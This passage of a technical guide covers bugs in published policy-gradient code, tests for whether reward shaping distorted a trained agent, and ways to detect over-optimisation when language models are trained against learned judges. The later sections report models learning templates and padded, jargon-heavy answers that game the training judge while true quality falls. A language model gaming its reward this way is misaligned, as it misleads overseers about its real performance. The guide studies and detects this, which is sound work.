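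Tucker and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task where an agent steers a point mass and most of the quantities have exact formulas. They also measured the variance for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. With plain returns, most of the variance came from events after the action. With generalised advantage estimation, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but a learned one did no better than a learned baseline that depended only on the state. Lower variance therefore could not explain the reported gains, so they examined the published code.

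The code for Q-Prop and a related method, IPG, divided the main term of the gradient by its standard deviation in the batch, but not the term that corrects for the action-dependent baseline. In the earlier example with a baseline of 1.0 for X and 0.5 for Y, the main term averages −0.3 and the correction is 0.5, which gives a total of 0.2. The rewards minus the baseline have a standard deviation of 0.52. Dividing only the main term by this turns −0.3 into −0.57. The total is then −0.07, so training moves towards the worse action. Dividing both terms gives a total of 0.38, which changes only the step size.

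This fault also makes the direction of learning depend on the units of the reward. If all rewards and the baseline are multiplied by ten, the faulty total is +4.4, and training moves towards X. A quick check for such errors is to rescale the rewards and everything learned from them, then see whether the average gradient keeps its direction.

Another method, based on Stein control variates, fitted its baseline to a batch and then used it on the same batch, which Schulman and colleagues had warned against. Its paper also reported up to a million times less variance than with an ordinary baseline. Tucker and colleagues traced this to a poorly trained value function, and achieved a similar reduction by adding a baseline that depended only on the state. The code for the control experiments on a third method, LAX, measured the variance of an estimator that neither compared method used. An earlier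 bug had also given LAX a different advantage estimator from the method it was compared with. With both problems fixed, LAX did no better than a state-dependent baseline.

An auditor can test whether such a detail matters with an ablation, which means changing only that detail and training again. The comparison of Q-Prop with TRPO described earlier was an ablation, with ten random seeds and batches of 5,000 steps. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the unbiased version of Q-Prop matched TRPO, and the biased version beat both. "Unbiased" here means only that Q-Prop added no further bias, because the experiments still used an imperfect critic and gave late visits full weight.

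A better score is therefore not evidence that an estimator is unbiased, because the score reflects the combined effect of everything in the program.

### Later audits

Correcting a bias can also improve results. After their test with binary sequences, Shah and colleagues trained language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The unbiased penalty, with k1 in the reward, gave better results than k3 in the loss. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average relative gain was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science questions, which were not part of the training. Among the biased versions, training was stable with k3 in the loss and often unstable with k1 in the loss, and it partly or completely collapsed with k3 in the reward.

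For some faults, an engineer can limit the possible bias without a reference gradient. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) considers training in which one program generates the text and another computes the gradients. It proves that the resulting bias is at most

2 · A_max · G · D,

where A_max is the largest advantage, G is the largest length of grad log pi, and D is the average total variation distance between the two programs' policies. In the earlier example, the training program gave X a probability of 0.5 while the generating program picked it 60 per cent of the time. Without a baseline, the bound is 2 × 1.0 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the actual bias is 0.36. The engineer can estimate a related bound from the token probabilities that the two programs assign to the generated text.

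Auditors can also compare programs that are supposed to implement the same algorithm. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five runs per game. Three exceeded human scores in half of their runs, and the other two did so in less than 15 per cent.

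The three better implementations still differed significantly from one another in nine games. Hundal and colleagues removed differences in the code one at a time. Changing how the programs clipped or averaged gradients did not affect the discrepancies, but giving all three the same limit on episode length removed them in three of the nine games. They did not find the cause in the other six. They also repeated three experiments from an earlier study that used DDPG, this time with a different implementation of the algorithm, and two of the three conclusions changed.

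Such comparisons can show that programs differ, but not which of them is biased. They also can't detect a fault that all the programs share, such as the missing factor gamma^t that Nota and Thomas found in all eight algorithms they reviewed. Detecting a shared fault requires a reference gradient that does not come from the same code.

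## Testing whether shaping has distorted the trained policy

Engineers also need to test the trained agent, because a shaping reward can pass every check before training and still leave the agent with a poor policy, or fail the checks and may do no harm in the task at hand. The three-state loop shows what each test can detect. With gamma = 0.9, a goal reward of 5 and the faulty bonuses of 1 for the first two moves, the agent learns to loop forever.

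### Scoring the policy on the task reward alone

The training program should record the task reward and the shaping reward separately. At regular intervals, it should run the current policy with learning turned off and compute its task return. If the shaped return keeps rising while the task return stalls or falls, the agent may be learning the wrong behaviour. The looping agent's shaped return climbs to 7.01, more than the 5.95 it would get by going straight to the goal, but its task return stays at 0.

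*When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports this pattern in reward functions written by a language model. In the DoorKey puzzle described earlier, one generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, collected a high reward and solved the puzzle only about 5 per cent of the time. With the study's gamma of 0.99, 0.02 per step adds up to a discounted return of up to 2, compared with at most 1 for reaching the goal.

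The study also tried an automatic warning that went off when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20 per cent. The language model then revised its reward function. On another puzzle, KeyCorridor, success rose from 71 to 100 per cent when the researchers removed the warning, although each figure comes from only three runs. The warning had probably prompted revisions of rewards that already worked. In two simulated running tasks with no definition of success, the recorded success rate was always zero, so the warning went off every time and the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

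Adding up rewards without discounting can also produce a misleading gap between the two returns, because potential-based shaping cancels only in the discounted sum. Training logs often show the undiscounted sum. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) analyses a grid task with a potential of −1 at the start that rises to 0 at the goal. With gamma = 0.99, an agent that never leaves the start earns a shaping reward of 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over a full episode of 324 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps has an undiscounted sum of about 2.0, so standing still looks better. The discounted sums are 0.96 for standing still and about 1.78 for reaching the goal.

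### Measuring regret

A stalled task return may mean that the agent has found the best policy, so the engineer needs an optimal return to compare it with. In a small task, exact planning gives this value. The best return from A is 4.05 and the looping agent gets 0, so its regret is 4.05, the largest possible in this task.

In larger tasks, the usual reference is an agent trained without shaping. The gap in task return between the shaped and unshaped agents is only a lower bound on the regret, because the unshaped agent may fall short of the optimum. If the unshaped agent barely learns, it is useless as a reference, and the highest task return that any agent has achieved is a better one. In DoorKey, for example, unshaped agents solved the puzzle 2.3 per cent of the time after 3,000 episodes and 4.7 per cent after 4,500, while agents with a hand-written shaping reward reached 100 per cent.

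The comparison also depends on the amount of training. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the unshaped agent had an average return of 453 after 1,000 episodes, while an agent whose reward the language model had revised in several rounds reached 525. However, the revisions had used another 600 episodes of trial runs, and an unshaped agent trained for all 1,600 episodes reached 882. The whole procedure was therefore a poor use of training time, but this does not show that the revised reward was harmful, because the final shaped agent trained for only 1,000 episodes. Testing the reward itself requires final runs of equal length.

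In some puzzles, shaping made results worse even with equal training. In LavaGap, where the agent must avoid lava, the success rate was 64 per cent without shaping and 38 per cent with rewards that the language model wrote in a single attempt. Such a shortfall could mean that the rewards changed the best policy or only slowed learning.

Bahrpeyma recommends spending similar effort on tuning the shaped and unshaped agents. If the shaping reward changes during training, the engineer should also test a version with the reward's updates frozen. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether an effect comes from the content of the shaping reward or from the way it changes.

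### Varying the weight of the shaping reward

If shaping leaves the optimum unchanged and learning converges, the final task return should be the same for every weight on the shaping reward. Suppose a weight w multiplies both bonuses in the loop. Looping is then worth 7.01w and going to the goal is worth 4.05 + 1.9w, so looping is better when w exceeds 0.79. The final task return falls from 4.05 to 0 when w passes this threshold. An engineer who tried only weights from 0.1 to 0.5 would conclude that the bonuses were safe, so the test should include weights well above the intended one. With potential-based shaping, the best policy has a task return of 4.05 at every weight.

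In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. Their baseline reward was mainly for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. They added three shaping terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned leg joints. Each term rewarded good posture at every step in its ordinary form, but only improvements in posture in its potential-based form. They trained ten agents with each form and ten without shaping, all with PPO, and compared them by the baseline reward alone.

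All three groups performed similarly. The agents with potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher return, while those with ordinary shaping ended slightly below the unshaped agents. The variance between runs was 0.95 with potential-based shaping, 1.91 with ordinary shaping and 2.03 without shaping. With ten runs per group, the standard error of the difference between the potential-based and unshaped averages is about 0.55, so a small advantage could be due to chance.

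Changing the weights had a much clearer effect. Jeon and colleagues varied one shaping term at a time from a tenth of its tuned weight to ten times that weight. The potential-based agents performed consistently over most of this range. When ordinary shaping terms had large weights, the agents perfected their posture but ran worse. The term for an upright torso impaired running the most, since a runner's torso naturally leans and swings. Even at the tuned weights, agents trained with the ordinary height term ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the term's target, while the potential-based agents ran at 0.639 metres.

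The potential-based terms in this study did not have the exact guarantee. To make learning more stable, Jeon and colleagues left gamma out of the shaping formula but kept a discount factor of 0.99 in PPO. Since

Phi(s') − Phi(s) = [0.99 Phi(s') − Phi(s)] + 0.01 Phi(s'),

the agent received proper potential-based shaping plus an ordinary posture reward of 1 per cent of the potential. Even at ten times the tuned weight, this ordinary part was only a tenth of the original potential. The small remainder may explain why the task return hardly changed with the weight although the optimum was not strictly preserved.

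The task reward may also leave out something the designer wants. Robots trained without shaping ran with their legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns, and both forms of shaping corrected this. The ordinary shaping terms therefore improved the gait while slightly lowering the baseline return.

A change in the final return does not prove that the objective has changed. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, trained a simulated four-legged robot without any task reward. A network learned from a language model's preferences to score each state, and the robot's reward was the change in score from one state to the next, without gamma. In an endless episode with a fixed scoring network, the discounted sum of these changes equals

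(1 − gamma) · (discounted sum of all later scores) − (score at the start).

Rewarding the change in score ranks policies exactly as rewarding the score itself would. Yet Chen and colleagues found that their robot learned faster and performed better when they rewarded the change. The two objectives were not exactly equal in their experiment, because the scoring network was updated during training and episodes could end, but most of the difference in results probably came from how the robot learned rather than from this mismatch.

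A large weight can also slow learning when a program normalises the combined reward, because a larger shaping reward then makes the task reward relatively smaller. Longer training at the highest weights helps to distinguish slow learning from a changed optimum, because only a shortfall due to slow learning should shrink. A task return that stays constant across weights is informative only if some of the weights were large enough to affect learning.

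### Supplying a misleading signal

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* used bad advice to show that dynamic potential-based advice does not always preserve the best policy, despite its guarantee. Tests with helpful advice did not reveal this. An engineer testing a method that is supposed to preserve the best policy under any guidance should therefore give it guidance that rewards a particular mistake.

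Reversing the sign of the shaping reward may not expose a faulty method. If the two bonuses in the loop become penalties of 1, looping is worth −7.01 and going to the goal 2.15, so the agent goes to the goal and the faulty method passes. A bonus for returning from C to A is a better test if it is large enough. With a bonus of 1, looping forever from C is worth 3.69, less than the 5 for leaving. With a bonus of 2, looping is worth 7.38, so the agent loops. A misleading potential would not make the agent loop, because the agent would lose the reward when it left A again.

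A misleading potential can make an agent perform worse during training even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In LavaCrossing, the agent has to find the single opening in a line of lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores the lava. This potential is negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where it is zero, so stepping into lava gives a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, this reward is about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The discounted shaping total over a whole episode is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal. But early in training, agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often as unshaped agents, and they did not learn detectably faster. A potential based on the shortest safe path did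 speed up learning.

An agent that fails when given misleading guidance may have stopped exploring too soon, so the engineer should repeat the test with more random actions. Passing the test shows only that the method can withstand that guidance at that strength.

### Switching shaping off

To test whether shaping is holding the trained agent back, the engineer can make two copies of it, switch shaping off for one, and train both for the same length of time. If only the copy without shaping improves, the shaping reward was holding the agent back. The engineer needs the copy with shaping for comparison because extra training alone could also improve the agent.

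Once the bonuses stop, the looping agent will eventually leave C if it has learned that leaving is worth 5. But a greedy agent that has never tried leaving may keep looping, as it may after an exploration bonus fades. A failure to recover is therefore ambiguous unless the agent takes enough random actions to discover what leaving is worth.

Performance may also drop temporarily because the critic's estimates still include the shaping rewards. With potential-based shaping, the engineer can prevent this by adding Phi(s) to those estimates.

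The reverse experiment can be more informative. The engineer starts with an agent that already performs the task well, switches shaping on, and lets it keep learning with some exploration. In the loop, an agent that always leaves C will find that going back once and then leaving is worth 0.9 × 5.95 = 5.36 with the faulty bonuses, compared with 5 for leaving at once, so it will abandon the best policy. Too little training or exploration cannot explain this change, because the agent already knew how to reach the goal. An agent that keeps the good policy may not have explored enough to find a way to exploit the shaping reward.

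### Watching what the agent does

Recorded episodes can show how an agent earns its reward. Useful measurements include how often it revisits the same states, how long it goes without progress, and when and how episodes end. Loops suggest that the agent can collect a bonus repeatedly. For example, the looping agent revisits C every three steps and never finishes an episode. Stalling or late endings suggest that an agent receives a positive reward on every step, and early endings suggest that it is penalized for each step or rewarded for ending the episode.

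Khabibullaev and Dandekar's 160 training runs show why loops alone are not enough evidence that shaping has distorted the policy. In 20 of these runs, the agents received a bonus for getting closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away. Moving back and forth between two squares was worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal, and none of these agents learned the task. But in a task without lava, some agents with potential-based shaping and a 5-by-5 view also got stuck in loops and never learned, even though their shaping reward could hardly change the ranking of policies. Shifting the potential so that standing still was slightly penalized did not solve the problem.

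Strange behaviour can also come from the task reward. Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, rewarded a simulated two-legged walker only for its speed, and it learned to drag its torso along the ground. They then trained it with the same reward but took a quarter of the stored experience from a conventional controller that walked upright. The walker learned to walk upright in all five runs, with a similar return. Before blaming shaping for strange behaviour, the engineer should check whether unshaped agents behave the same way.

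### Finding the cause

A low task return can result from a changed objective, too little training, lost exploration or an unlucky random seed. If a good policy for the task is available, the engineer can compare it with the trained policy under both the task reward and the shaped reward, using the training discount and the same starting states. The looping agent scores 7.01 under the shaped reward, compared with 5.95 for the good policy, but 0 under the task reward, compared with 4.05. Since the good policy is optimal for the task, its lower score under the shaped reward proves that shaping has changed the best policy. An agent that has merely learned too little would do worse than the good policy under both rewards, but doing worse under both does not prove that the shaping reward is harmless.

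Repeated runs show how much a result depends on the random seed. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* trained ten agents on DoorKey with the same generated reward and different seeds, and the standard deviation of their success rates was only 0.3 percentage points. With ten different generated rewards and one seed, it was 47.5 points. The paper also tested five rewards with five seeds each. The choice of reward accounted for about 96 per cent of the variance on DoorKey, with an uncertainty interval from 66 to 100 per cent, but only about 7 per cent on Hopper. One failed run is therefore good evidence against a reward on DoorKey but weak evidence on Hopper. Failure with every seed rules out an unlucky seed but not poor exploration, which can affect all runs in the same way.

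| Result | Conclusion | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped return rises while task return stalls below a known achievable level | The agent is improving at something other than the task | Whether both returns use the training discount |
| Trained policy beats a task-optimal policy under the shaped reward but not under the task reward | Shaping has changed the best policy | Starting states, terminal rewards and sampling error |
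| Trained policy is worse under both rewards | The agent has not learned enough; the objective may or may not have changed | Longer training and more exploration |
| Task return is the same at all shaping weights | No distortion found in this range | Whether the weights were large enough to affect learning |
| Task return falls at high weights and longer training does not help | A changed objective is likely | Reward normalisation and exploration |
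| Only the copy without shaping recovers | Shaping was holding the agent back, through its objective or its learning | Whether several seeds agree |
| Neither copy recovers | The cause is still unclear | Whether the agent still tries other actions |
| Only some seeds fail | Exploration or chance plays a large part | More runs with the same reward |

### When the reward is learned

These comparisons require a task reward. When a learned model or another language model provides the only reward, the engineer needs an evaluator not used in training, such as human judges, a stronger model or questions with known answers. If the training reward keeps rising while the evaluator's score falls, the agent has probably begun to exploit errors in the reward, which researchers call over-optimisation.

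In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with GRPO to answer medical questions. A cheap language model checked each answer against a list of criteria. The reward was the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one from another company graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent by step 600.

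A constant bias in either judge cannot explain this divergence, because it would shift a whole curve up or down without changing its direction. A failure to generalise to the new questions cannot explain it either, since both judges graded the same answers. But the stronger judge's errors may change with the model's style. If that judge unfairly marks down bulleted lists, for example, its scores will fall as the model uses more of them. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined which criteria the training judge credited too generously and how the answers changed. Both analyses suggested that the model had learned templates that scored well with the training judge.

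This calculation shows why true quality can first rise and then fall as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose 50 per cent of a model's answers are useless, 49 per cent are good, and 1 per cent are padded and only look good. The three kinds of answer have true values of 0, 1 and 0, but the reward model rates them 0, 1 and 1.5. The formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty yields the averages below, where a smaller penalty weight beta means stronger optimisation.

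| Beta | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (almost no optimisation) | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1/2 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1/8 | 1.26 | 0.47 |

The model at first mainly replaces useless answers with good ones, then later replaces good answers with padded ones. If the reward model rated the padded answers at 0.9, still far too high, the true value would keep rising towards 1. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports this with simulated reward errors. When the errors affected the best answers, the model's win rate in comparisons collapsed as optimisation continued. When the reward ranked the top 10 per cent correctly, performance approached the best achievable even if the other rankings were wrong.

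An imperfect reward does not always make true quality rise to a peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every rating leaves the ranking intact and causes no decline. It also cites theoretical work in which true quality falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. An evaluator should therefore start measuring true quality early and continue throughout training.

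In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions was already getting worse at step 45 of 476. The training reward had risen from −0.35 at step 15 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions had fallen from 50 to 33 per cent. That drop was only 14 questions, but the final result leaves little doubt that the model got worse. Of 320 held-out questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

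The engineer also has to rule out technical causes. *What Broke & Why* describes a model whose exact-match score on held-out questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent while its training score rose. Doubling the maximum answer length did not prevent a later collapse, so the length limit was not the main cause.

Stopping training at the evaluator's peak uses the evaluator to select the model. Yang and colleagues' schedule gives 30 scores over 600 steps, and the highest of several noisy scores overestimates quality on average. Testing the chosen model on new questions gives a fairer estimate. Yang and colleagues also randomly left some criteria out of the reward at each step, which makes a single template less rewarding. With about half the criteria removed, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all criteria counted.
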